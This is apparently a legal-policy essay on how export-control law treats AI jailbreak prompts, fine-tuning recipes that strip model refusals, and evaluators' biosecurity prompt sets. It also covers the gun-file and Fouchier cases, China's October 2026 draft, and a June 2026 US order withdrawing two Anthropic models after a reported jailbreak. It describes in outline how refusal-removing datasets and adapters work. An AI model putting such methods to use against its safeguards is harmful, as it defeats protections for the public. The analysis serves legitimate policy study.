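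The reasoning about developers does not apply to open-weight models, which Just Security does not cover. When a person abroad runs a downloaded model, nobody in the United States sends the output, so controlling outputs would do little to restrict fine-tuning recipes.

An AI company may also make a deemed export inside its own offices if a foreign employee draws controlled information out of a model under development. These models may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, the company would log employees' conversations with the model, restrict access and screen staff.

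### Evaluators and their foreign colleagues

Export controls can apply at several stages of an evaluation project. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example that the EAR may control prompts meant to draw out methods for making ricin, a plant toxin. The ITAR may cover a testing protocol that reveals how to weaponise anthrax spores. Reports of the results can also contain controlled information, as can the material developers share while fixing problems the tests found.

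Some parts of a prompt set carry more risk than others. The question "How would you make this toxin?" contains no information about making it, but a question that describes a half-finished process and asks what went wrong may contain quite a lot, and a marking key with the right answer contains more. An evaluator could reasonably send the jailbreak wording and the uninformative questions freely, and hold back the key until she knows whether she needs a licence. Sharing facts from published papers doesn't require a licence, but a collection that combines them into new guidance may contain information that no paper has published.

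Her colleague could also get controlled information by running her uninformative questions on the model, if it answers them well. By Just Security's reasoning, the developer would then have released that information to him.

Bloomfield and colleagues note that both agencies can approve repeated transfers to named people over several years, so a new licence may not be needed each time. The EAR also have an exception for sharing technology with foreign government bodies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefence or counterproliferation. That exception might cover a tester at a government institute, but not one at a private firm.

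A separate rule in the EAR applies to US persons wherever they are, even if they send nothing. It forbids them to provide services without authorisation if they know the services "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. An evaluator who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might worry that she has broken this rule. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a good-faith test is not weapons work, which seems right, since the test is meant to stop such help from reaching anyone. They still want BIS to confirm this because the penalties include prison.

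According to the same paper, one benefit of the present rules is that a developer that might be liable for what its model tells foreign users has a reason to find out what the model knows. But the rules can also delay the tests needed to find out.

### Classifying the three examples

The table applies the definitions as they stood in early December 2026, leaving aside recipients and uses that need a licence whatever the item.

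| Text | Listed item | Required information | Destination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted prompt | None | None | Anywhere, because anyone can read it | No licence |
| Fine-tuning recipe, shared privately | None for the altered model | None in the explanation or script; possibly some in the dataset | Matters little for an unlisted item, except for embargoed countries | Usually no licence |
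| Evaluator's prompt set | A toxin or pathogen, if the set reveals how to make it | Any unpublished production details, most likely in the marking key | The colleague's country of nationality | Possibly a licence |

The result for the posted prompt is the most secure of the three because its author has two independent arguments. The prompt contains no technology for a listed item, and she has published it.

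The recipe's dataset needs more care than its other parts. Some datasets for removing refusals pair harmful requests with full answers. If an answer explains an unpublished method for producing a listed toxin, it can be controlled technology regardless of what the recipe does to a model. A dataset whose answers only begin to comply, or deal with harmless subjects, would not raise this problem. The author might need a licence to send the first dataset to someone abroad but not the second, even if both removed a model's refusals equally well.

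Whether the evaluator needs a licence to share her marking key can depend on her colleague's nationality. Suppose the key contains unpublished details about producing ricin, and only the EAR apply. She would probably need a licence to send it to a Brazilian colleague but not to a British one, because Britain belongs to the Australia Group and Brazil does not. If the key instead described an agent modified for military use, the ITAR would apply and she would need approval for either colleague.

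These results are roughly the opposite of what a regulator worried about misuse might want. The evaluator, who is trying to make models safer and is writing to one known expert, is the most likely to need a licence, while the recipe's author usually needs none to send strangers a method for removing safeguards. This is because the definitions were written to protect knowledge about making weapons, and only the evaluator's text is likely to contain much of it.

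### What BIS or Congress could add

BIS has broad power to change the list of controlled items. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which items need a licence. A section of the Act also allows final rules without advance notice or public comment, and BIS relied on it in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

The quicker one is the 0Y521 series, a set of temporary entries in which a letter for the type of item replaces the Y, such as D for software or E for technology. BIS can use it for an item that has no entry yet but gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that warrants control for foreign policy reasons. The item then needs a licence for every destination except Canada. An entry lasts one year, and BIS can ordinarily extend it twice, a year at a time, while the government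 seeks agreement from other countries. In January 2020 BIS used the series for software designed to train neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery.

Section 1758 of the Act provides a slower route to controlling "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials from several departments must consider whether the technology is being developed abroad, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would keep the technology from spreading. The public must also have a chance to comment. A control would do little to stop jailbreaks from spreading, since people everywhere write them. In 2025, BIS declined to control weaker models, partly because foreign sources already supplied them.

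To control the posted prompt, BIS could create a temporary 0E521 entry for techniques that bypass an AI model's safeguards, or extend the access-information rule from passwords to jailbreaks. Neither change would cover this prompt unless BIS also dealt with the exclusion for published information. The entry would also need a threshold, or it would cover every odd prompt that a model answers. ECCN 4E091 used a number that a developer could calculate, but there is no comparable number for a jailbreak. A severity score that changes whenever a rival model improves would be hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement for "predictable" rules.

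The fine-tuning recipe would be easier to describe. Restoring ECCN 4E091 alone would not cover it, because of that entry's exclusion for published weights and its allowance for fine-tuning. BIS could instead list models above a certain capability whose safeguards someone has removed, together with the technology and software for producing them. The absence of safeguards would then be a controlled characteristic, and the recipe would be peculiarly responsible for it. The new entry could cover a private transfer of the explanation, the dataset and the script. It could also apply to researchers who remove safeguards to study how to make them harder to remove, unless BIS wrote an exception.

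The State Department has less room to act because the ITAR are meant for military items, although the Munitions List has a category for articles that officials have not yet placed elsewhere. A model built for targeting weapons would fit, but it would be hard to justify including a method for making a general-purpose chatbot stop refusing requests.

Removing a requirement would help the evaluator. Bloomfield and colleagues propose matching exceptions in the EAR and the ITAR for approved organisations that test models for biological risks. The exceptions could be limited to colleagues from low-risk countries and depend on staff screening, record-keeping and audits. BIS took a similar approach in ECCN 4E091 when it exempted many deemed exports based on where the employer was headquartered. A careless new control could just as easily make the evaluator's position worse. The list's entry for encryption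 technology covers some results of tests on security features, and a similar note for AI models could require a licence for her test results even if they contained nothing about toxins.

Congress could make any of these changes directly, and could order BIS to control jailbreaks without going through Section 1758. It could also control information about removing safeguards without requiring that the information relate to a listed item. That would solve the classification problem, but it would drop the requirement that has kept most ordinary technical writing outside export law.

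## The exclusion for published information and its exceptions

An engineer who needs a licence to email a controlled manufacturing method to a customer in Brazil can usually post the same method on an open website without a licence. Both the EAR and the ITAR exclude information that is already public, but they differ on whether an author may make it public without first getting permission.

### What counts as published under the EAR

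Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is not subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include publication through subscriptions that anyone can buy, public libraries, open conferences and websites open to the public. The exclusion protects ordinary scientific exchange and spares officials from enforcing a control that could no longer work.

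The posted prompt meets this test because its author put it on a forum that anyone can read. Even if BIS created a temporary entry for jailbreak techniques, this prompt would stay outside the EAR. It doesn't matter how dangerous the prompt is, how many people read it or why the author posted it. The same prompt in an invitation-only chat group would not count as published, and neither would a copy whose readers had to promise not to pass it on. A paid newsletter could count if anyone may subscribe.

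Under the EAR, the evaluator probably needs a licence to send a Brazilian colleague a marking key with unpublished details about ricin. Because of the exclusion, she could post the key publicly without a licence, even though that is more dangerous. Posting it might still break other laws, and no responsible tester would do it.

Some documents qualify for the exclusion before they are public. An author who intends a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to become public once accepted can send it to co-authors, journal editors or reviewers, including foreign ones. She can also send it to the organisers of open conferences and to researchers doing fundamental research. The fine-tuning recipe's author could submit it to an open workshop under this rule, but could not rely on the rule to send it privately to a few acquaintances.

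### Fundamental research

Section 734.8 of the EAR excludes technology and software that result from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor briefly delays a paper to protect a patent or remove its own confidential information, but not if the sponsor can veto publication.

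The exclusion covers results but not all the material used to produce them. A controlled document that a company lends to a university team stays controlled, even if the team publishes everything it learns.

This limits how much the exclusion can help people who test AI models. Developers often give outside testers early access under confidentiality agreements, and a tester who has agreed to withhold her findings can't call them fundamental research. The evaluator also keeps her prompts private so that future models don't train on them. She could publish a report on how the model performed and rely on the exclusion for it, but not for the prompts.

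The ITAR's exclusion covers fundamental research only at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so a tester at a company or an independent nonprofit can't use it. The EAR have no such limit.

### Whether first publication needs approval

In the ITAR, "public domain" means public information and has nothing to do with copyright. Section 120.34 lists eight ways information can qualify, including through bookstores, libraries, patents and conferences in the United States. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)*, a short guide for researchers, adds websites without access controls, but the regulation's list doesn't mention the internet. The closest item is public release in any form "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency".

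Lawyers have read this list in two ways. On the first reading, information in a public library is in the public domain however it got there, so an author can free technical data from the ITAR by publishing it. Only one of the eight routes mentions prior approval for a release, which suggests that the others don't require it. On the second reading, which the State Department favours, the list describes information that is already lawfully public, so the first person to publish technical data is exporting it to everyone and needs approval. The practical argument for this reading is that otherwise anyone refused a licence to email a missile drawing could free it from the ITAR by posting it online.

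A footnote in the ITAR once made authors responsible for getting government approval before they published technical data. Justice Department lawyers doubted that the footnote was constitutional. The State Department dropped it in 1984 but still believed that authors needed approval.

In June 2015 the department proposed writing its view into the regulations. The new definition would have recognised posting on the internet as a form of publication, as the EAR do. But technical data would not have entered the public domain if released without approval from the State Department, the Defense Department's security reviewers or another authorised official. The proposal would also have made it a violation to pass on such data knowing that nobody had approved its release. The rule could have applied to people who had never worked with weapons, such as a blogger who linked to a leaked design.

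The department said it was only making an existing requirement more explicit. Universities, gun-rights groups and others objected, many on free-speech grounds. In June 2016 the State Department adopted other parts of the proposal, including new definitions of "export" and "release", but did not change the public-domain definition. The U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) later reorganised the ITAR's definitions and gave the public-domain definition its current number, again without adding the approval requirement.

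BIS proposed new definitions on the same day in 2015, and the version it completed a year later did not require approval for publication. In an example from guidance that BIS had long printed alongside its rules, a scientist needed no licence to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal. The difference between the agencies matters little for the posted prompt, which contains no technical data. However, if the evaluator's marking key contained ITAR data about weaponising a pathogen, the State Department would consider posting it a violation.

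### The gun-file dispute

The State Department had already applied its reading to a publisher. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic single-shot pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. Users downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The department's enforcement office then wrote to the company, saying that it might have released technical data without authorisation. The office told it to treat ten sets of files as controlled until the department had decided whether the ITAR applied to each.

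Defense Distributed took the files down, although copies stayed up on other sites. It asked for the decisions the letter required and waited almost two years for them. In June 2015 the department decided that some of the files, including those for the Liberator, were technical data.

By then Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had sued. They argued, among other things, that the approval requirement was a prior restraint, and asked for a preliminary injunction that would let them post the files while the case continued. The trial judge refused. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal two to one.

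The majority weighed the harm of wrongly refusing the injunction against the harm of wrongly granting it, without deciding whether the First Amendment claim was likely to succeed. A wrongful refusal would temporarily deprive the company of its right to speak, while a wrongful grant would leave the files online permanently, even if the government won in the end. Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the government was restraining domestic speech and that the majority had avoided the main issue.

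The majority's reasoning would apply more strongly to the fine-tuning recipe than to the posted prompt. A judge who wrongly allowed the recipe's publication could not undo the mistake, whereas the developer of a closed model can often patch a jailbreak during the lawsuit.

In January 2018, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. The government had won at every stage, but it settled that June. The State Department agreed to pursue a rule removing the files from the Munitions List, to suspend the control in the meantime, and to give Defense Distributed a letter approving the files for public release. It also paid the plaintiffs nearly $40,000.

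Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle at the end of July 2018, and more states joined later. Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the suspension and the letter within a day, and set both aside permanently in November 2019. He relied on administrative law, not the First Amendment. The department had not given Congress the notice the law requires before an item leaves the Munitions List, and had not adequately explained why files it had recently described as a threat to national security no longer needed control.

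Lasnik pointed out that the ITAR did not stop people from mailing or emailing the files within the United States. Wilson soon began selling them to American buyers by post. An export control on recipes would have the same gap, because one American can generally give controlled information to another inside the country without a licence.

The Trump administration then moved most non-military firearms, and information about them, from the ITAR to the EAR. The State and Commerce Departments proposed this in May 2018 and published their final rules together on 23 January 2020. State's rule is Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2020), and Commerce's is BIS's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020). The EAR's ordinary exclusion would have let anyone post the gun files. After objections to the proposal, BIS added an exception that keeps some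 of the files under control.

Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia were not satisfied and sued again. In March 2020 another Seattle judge blocked the transfer of the 3D-printing files to Commerce, so they stayed under the ITAR while other gun information moved. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing these decisions. Once that ruling took effect on 26 May 2021, the State Department's 2020 rule applied in full and licence requests for the files went to Commerce, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021).

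Six years of federal litigation therefore ended without a ruling on whether the State Department could constitutionally require approval before publication. The dispute over New Jersey's own gun-file law dealt more fully with whether such files are speech.

### Two exceptions for published material

The EAR now contain two exceptions under which public material can still be controlled. Each works differently and offers a possible model for regulating jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning recipes.

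Under the older exception, published encryption software classified under ECCN 5D002 stays subject to the EAR unless it meets the conditions in section 742.15(b). For source code, the main condition used to be an email to BIS and the National Security Agency giving the web address or a copy. Since 2021 BIS has required the email only for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and that their designers have not otherwise published. Compiled programs, which a computer can run directly, fall outside the EAR if they are public and the matching source code qualifies. A printed book of encryption code falls outside the EAR without meeting these conditions, but the same code on a disk must meet them.

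This arrangement followed the cryptography cases of the 1990s, and authors now only have to notify the government and can publish without waiting for permission. A similar rule for fine-tuning recipes would let BIS see what people were releasing without delaying them. The rule might be more useful for jailbreaks if BIS passed each one to the affected developer. But without a waiting period, the developer would learn of the jailbreak no earlier than attackers did, and anonymous authors would probably ignore the rule.

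The gun-file exception is stricter. It covers software and technology for producing certain listed firearms, or their frames and receivers (the parts that hold the firing mechanism), if someone posts the material online in a format "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment. The rule's examples are AMF, which describes the shape of an object to be printed, and G-code, which specifies a machine's movements.

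A gunsmithing manual on the same website, an essay on the Liberator and a photograph of its parts all fall outside the exception. Working from a description means choosing materials, working out dimensions and cutting metal accurately, which takes far more skill than running a finished file on the right machine. BIS justified the exception on the grounds that the files are easy to get, production is hard to detect and the guns could do harm in the United States and allied countries. Because the exception covers only working files, it doesn't restrict public discussion of firearms, and publishers can tell whether it applies by looking at the file.

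Hobbyists often share designs in formats that free software can convert for a printer in minutes, and it is debatable whether such a file is "ready". If BIS reads the word strictly, a publisher can avoid the rule by leaving out that conversion, but under a looser reading the exception begins to cover drawings.

A file that falls within the exception can still be shared legally, but the usual licensing rules apply, so the author needs a licence wherever the list requires one. Since an open website reaches nearly every country, the practical choice is to block foreign users or not post the file.

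### Drafting an exception for jailbreaks and recipes

Both exceptions preserve controls that already exist elsewhere in the EAR, so a third one would do nothing unless BIS also listed something for it to preserve. Suppose BIS has created an entry for techniques and software that remove or bypass a model's safeguards. An exception modelled on the gun-file rule might then read:

*The EAR continue to apply to text, data, software or trained weights that a person posts on the internet, if a user can put them into an AI model or a training program without further work, and if doing so makes the model give detailed help with weapons or cyberattacks that its safeguards would otherwise block.*

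This is about as close to the gun-file rule as the subject allows. It requires ready-to-use material and a serious result, and it does not cover general discussion of how safeguards fail. How well it works depends on the form of the material.

The gun-file rule can separate working files from descriptions because a 3D printer can make a gun from a working file but not from an essay. A jailbreak, however, can be an ordinary paragraph that a person reads and a model also acts on. The draft covers a posted prompt because it is ready for insertion into a chat window. The draft also covers a newspaper article that quotes the prompt in full, a court filing that reproduces it and a warning from one company's security team to another.

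BIS could exclude plain English, but most jailbreaks, including the posted prompt, would then escape control. It could instead exclude quotation for news, research or criticism, but a person who wanted to spread a jailbreak could then qualify by adding two sentences of commentary. The words "without further work" are also a problem, because language models are good at turning a description into a finished text. Explaining a technique may therefore be very close to supplying a usable prompt. If BIS counted descriptions that a model could complete, the exception would cover much of the published research on AI security.

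The last condition in the draft would also make a prompt's legal status unstable, much as a severity score tied to rival models would. The exception would stop applying once developers had blocked the jailbreak. That is sensible policy, but a prompt's author could not tell from the prompt itself whether developers had blocked it.

A paper on jailbreaks may describe a class of attack in its main text and print working examples in an appendix. Under the draft, the exclusion would usually cover the main text but might not cover the appendix. Authors could withhold the examples or print only those that developers had already patched. Reviewers would then find it harder to check results, and independent testers would have less material for comparing models.

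BIS would also have to decide whether the new exception overrides the rules for manuscripts and fundamental research. If it did not, a university team could post a working recipe as a research result, while an independent programmer could not post the same files. If it did, a researcher might need a licence to send an appendix to a foreign reviewer. BIS could avoid this by following the gun-file model's focus on internet posting and controlling only the public version, leaving private peer review alone.

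The training script in the fine-tuning recipe looks more like a gun file, since a computer can run it. However, the script may be almost identical to one that trains a model to summarise medical notes, and much of what makes the result harmful can lie in the dataset. A rule covering every script that can remove safeguards would therefore include a great deal of standard training software. Limiting the rule to scripts that remove safeguards on their own might leave it covering almost nothing, because an author could post the script on one site and the data on another.

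The draft could treat a script and a dataset as one item if their author meant people to use them together. That would cover the recipe in the running example, but it would make the author's purpose part of the definition, which the gun-file rule avoids. Purpose may be hard to leave out, because researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A test based only on effects could therefore cover a company that was trying to improve its customer-service bot.

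**Trained add-on weights.** Programmers often fine-tune a model by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The additional weights are stored in a separate file, called an adapter, that users load with the model. An adapter that removes refusals is the nearest equivalent of a gun file. It contains numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, it works with a particular model, and using it takes no training data and very little skill. An exception limited to such files would not affect essays, prompts or most research papers.

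Such a rule would also be easy to avoid. A programmer can merge an adapter into the original model and post the whole altered model, so BIS would also have to cover complete models. BIS's former entry for model weights excluded published weights, and extending control to altered copies would reverse that choice for a large and popular class of files. The rule might also cover adapters made for fiction or security work if they weakened refusals on dangerous subjects. A tested threshold, such as a large rise in harmful answers on a fixed set of questions, would help narrow it. Even then, the posted prompt and the recipe's written explanation would remain uncontrolled, and a competent reader could use the explanation to make a new adapter.

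An exception for adapters and altered models therefore seems the most workable of these options, though it would not cover jailbreak prompts. Even a clearly drafted exception would have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

### The Dutch demand for a licence to publish

The Netherlands has tried to use export control against a scientific paper. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and his colleagues produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. A US advisory board recommended that journals leave out key details, then reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts.

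The Dutch government also objected, telling Fouchier that sending his paper to *Science*, an American journal, would be an export and required a licence. The European Union's dual-use regulation covered certain dangerous viruses and the technology for developing or producing them. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. *Science* published the paper that June.

The EU rules, like the American ones, exempted information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which they defined as work that seeks new knowledge and is not mainly directed at a practical aim. Erasmus MC argued that the paper was basic research and relied on previously published methods. The centre went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence.

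In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation exists to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The court found that the work had a practical aim and that, although many of the methods were public, the researchers had combined them and added steps of their own. In July 2015 the Amsterdam appeals court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence.

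The exemption in Fouchier's case covered only information that was *already* public, so the Dutch government treated sending his manuscript to an editor abroad as an export of unpublished technology. Under the EAR, his plan to publish would have been enough to let him send it. If officials applied the Dutch approach to AI, they could require a licence before a researcher sent a paper with a new fine-tuning recipe to a foreign conference, provided the recipe concerned a listed item, but they could do little about a jailbreak prompt already posted online.

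The district court's reasoning would also worry the evaluator. Even if her questions draw entirely on published papers, a marking key that selects and combines the facts could count as new information. The licence for Fouchier's paper, however, came quickly and did not require him to remove the methods. A government can thus demand a licence that it is not willing to refuse, and the control then mainly causes delay.

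### China's draft of October 2026

China has proposed broader export controls on AI technology. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement (商务部, 2026) excludes AI technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means.

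Technology that is not yet public is treated differently. In a Q&A published by the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that open-sourcing a listed AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence. The aim is to let exporters file and proceed almost at once. A Chinese developer releasing a new restricted model would therefore have to file first, but would not normally have to persuade an official. This falls between the EAR, which let an author publish without asking, and the Dutch requirement for an individual licence.

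The restricted list includes large models that meet any one of several conditions. These include training with at least 10²⁶ operations, having at least two trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's ten most capable models, according to Rong (荣, 2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis for the magazine *南风窗*. The training threshold matches the one in BIS's former entry for model weights.

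Rong's examples show that publishing a model's weights can exempt it from the new rules. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the parameter threshold and is closed, so the exemption doesn't apply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. Rong concludes that the rules would not restrict it in practice because DeepSeek has already published the full weights under a permissive licence. Open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would also be exempt, although both exceed the parameter threshold.

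Until the ministries adopt the final list, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign party take control of its owner. They must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, then report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television announced that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

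The draft also addresses harmful uses more directly than US export law does. In the ministry's examples, China would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson warned that malicious groups could use the prohibited technology to attack critical infrastructure or get past security defences. A private recipe for turning a model into a malware generator might fall within the prohibited category, but a recipe that only stopped a model from refusing would be less likely to. The automatic licence probably could not cover a prohibited technology, since Chinese law does not allow its export.

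A jailbreak that is already on a public forum would fall under the same exemption as an open model. Foreign users would keep their access to Chinese models, because the draft excludes use through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported. According to Xinhua, the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to a place abroad. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers meets that test, but answering the customer's questions from a server in China does not, even if the customer uses a jailbreak to get the answers.

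## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Under China's draft rules, a company does not export its model by answering a foreign user's questions from a domestic server. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in its June 2026 export order, which it issued after officials learned that researchers had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on it.

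### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

A report of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak reached senior officials within three days. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, former White House lead AI adviser David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused.

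At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required the company to get a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model. Commerce counted giving a foreign person access as one of these. A foreign person was anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

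Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, points out that people sign up for such services with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. Blocking foreign locations would not have been enough, because the order also applied to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. By midnight Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, including the UK AI Security Institute, which was still testing them.

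On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not change the requirement for Fable 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the approved organisations included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On the same day, another developer announced that it was limiting its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

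Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, testers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong, even though the failure of the old ones had led the department to act.

Anthropic also made four commitments:

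- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before release.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

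These commitments resemble the arrangement in an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government before major releases. R Street says the order explicitly bars mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of frontier models, and that the letter to Anthropic amounted to exactly that. However, companies can rarely enforce an executive order in court, so the conflict R Street describes was more a political embarrassment for the government than a legal defence for Anthropic.

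### The dispute over the finding

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety. The government did not publish its evidence.

Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Fable 5's filters block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and also many requests that resemble harmful ones but are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this second group a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get past the filters but obtain only help that was blocked as a precaution. Anthropic said the Amazon finding was a jailbreak of this kind.

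Anthropic supported this view with the tests on other models described earlier, in which even its small Haiku model could write the same exploit demonstration. Those tests are good evidence that Fable 5's answers in the report gave attackers little extra help. They are weaker evidence that the technique is harmless, because a method that elicits routine help on one task might elicit more dangerous help on another. Anthropic said the technique had exposed none of the advanced abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

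A cybersecurity researcher sided with Anthropic. Her opinion carries some weight because, unlike most commentators, she had reviewed the findings. R Street quotes her as saying that the Amazon team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". She added that if national defence was the goal, the government had undermined it.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. Such a fear would explain why Commerce relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and why it restricted Mythos 5 even though that model had fewer safeguards to bypass and only selected partners could use it.

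Rozenshtein raises the possibility that the government unfairly singled out Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Exempting those models looks like favouritism if the jailbreak was the real concern, but less so if the concern was a Chinese group's access to Mythos.

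Hoefer sees a disagreement about what should trigger a control. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether a model gives adversaries something they cannot already get elsewhere. Anthropic's defence and its scale for rating jailbreaks both rely on this approach. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough to justify a control, whatever rival models can do. Officials then don't have to track every competing model, and they can act before an ability has spread too widely to contain. But nearly every leading model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so companies have little idea which model might be controlled next.

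### The letter's two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a specific type of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published rule or public comment. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They suit that purpose well because a chipmaker knows what it is shipping and to whom, and a public rule would give buyers time to stock up.

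The letter to Anthropic was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. In it, Commerce cited two sources of authority.

The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers emerging and foundational technologies. It allows interim controls and lists informing a person that a licence is required as an example, which helps the government. However, the controls are meant for technologies officials have already identified through that section's slow process. Commerce could not have completed that process for these two models in the three days after their launch, so it would have had to rely on an earlier, broader identification.

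The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even an unlisted one, if it sees too great a risk that the item will go to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that such a risk had some factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do, but calls it unprecedented to use this section for a worldwide requirement that covers every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

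The government could reply that anyone can open an account on behalf of someone else, so a provider that can't identify its users can't keep out a Chinese intelligence agency by blocking access from China. This is a fair argument for requiring identity checks, but a weaker one for barring a Canadian employee of an American company when the provider knows who both are.

Both grounds also depend on the models being something the EAR control. A model's weights fit reasonably well, since they are a file that someone could copy and send abroad. But Commerce named the models, and Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Technology under the EAR must also relate to some other item, and Commerce did not name one. The EAR's definition of technology lists "models" among the forms that information can take,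 alongside blueprints and diagrams, but that wording dates to at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.

ECCN 4E091, the unenforced entry for model weights, would not have filled the gap, because it did not restrict customers' use of hosted models.

### Whether using a model is a release

Even if Fable 5 is controlled technology, Commerce would still have to show that Anthropic exports it by letting a foreigner ask it questions. For a user in the United States, the deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, which means the user must learn some of the controlled information. For a user abroad, something controlled must leave the country.

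A Fable 5 user sends a prompt to Anthropic's server and gets an answer back, but never sees the model's weights, source code or design. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. A Harvard Law Review piece concludes that treating a chat as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

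BIS's past advice on cloud computing supports the same conclusion. In 2009 it advised that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown lists two more advisory opinions, from 2011 and 2014, that support the same general approach, and says companies have relied on all three. The opinions reflect BIS's long-standing view that running software on an American server is not in itself an export. BIS can change such advice, but it had not withdrawn the opinions when Commerce took a different position in a confidential letter to one company.

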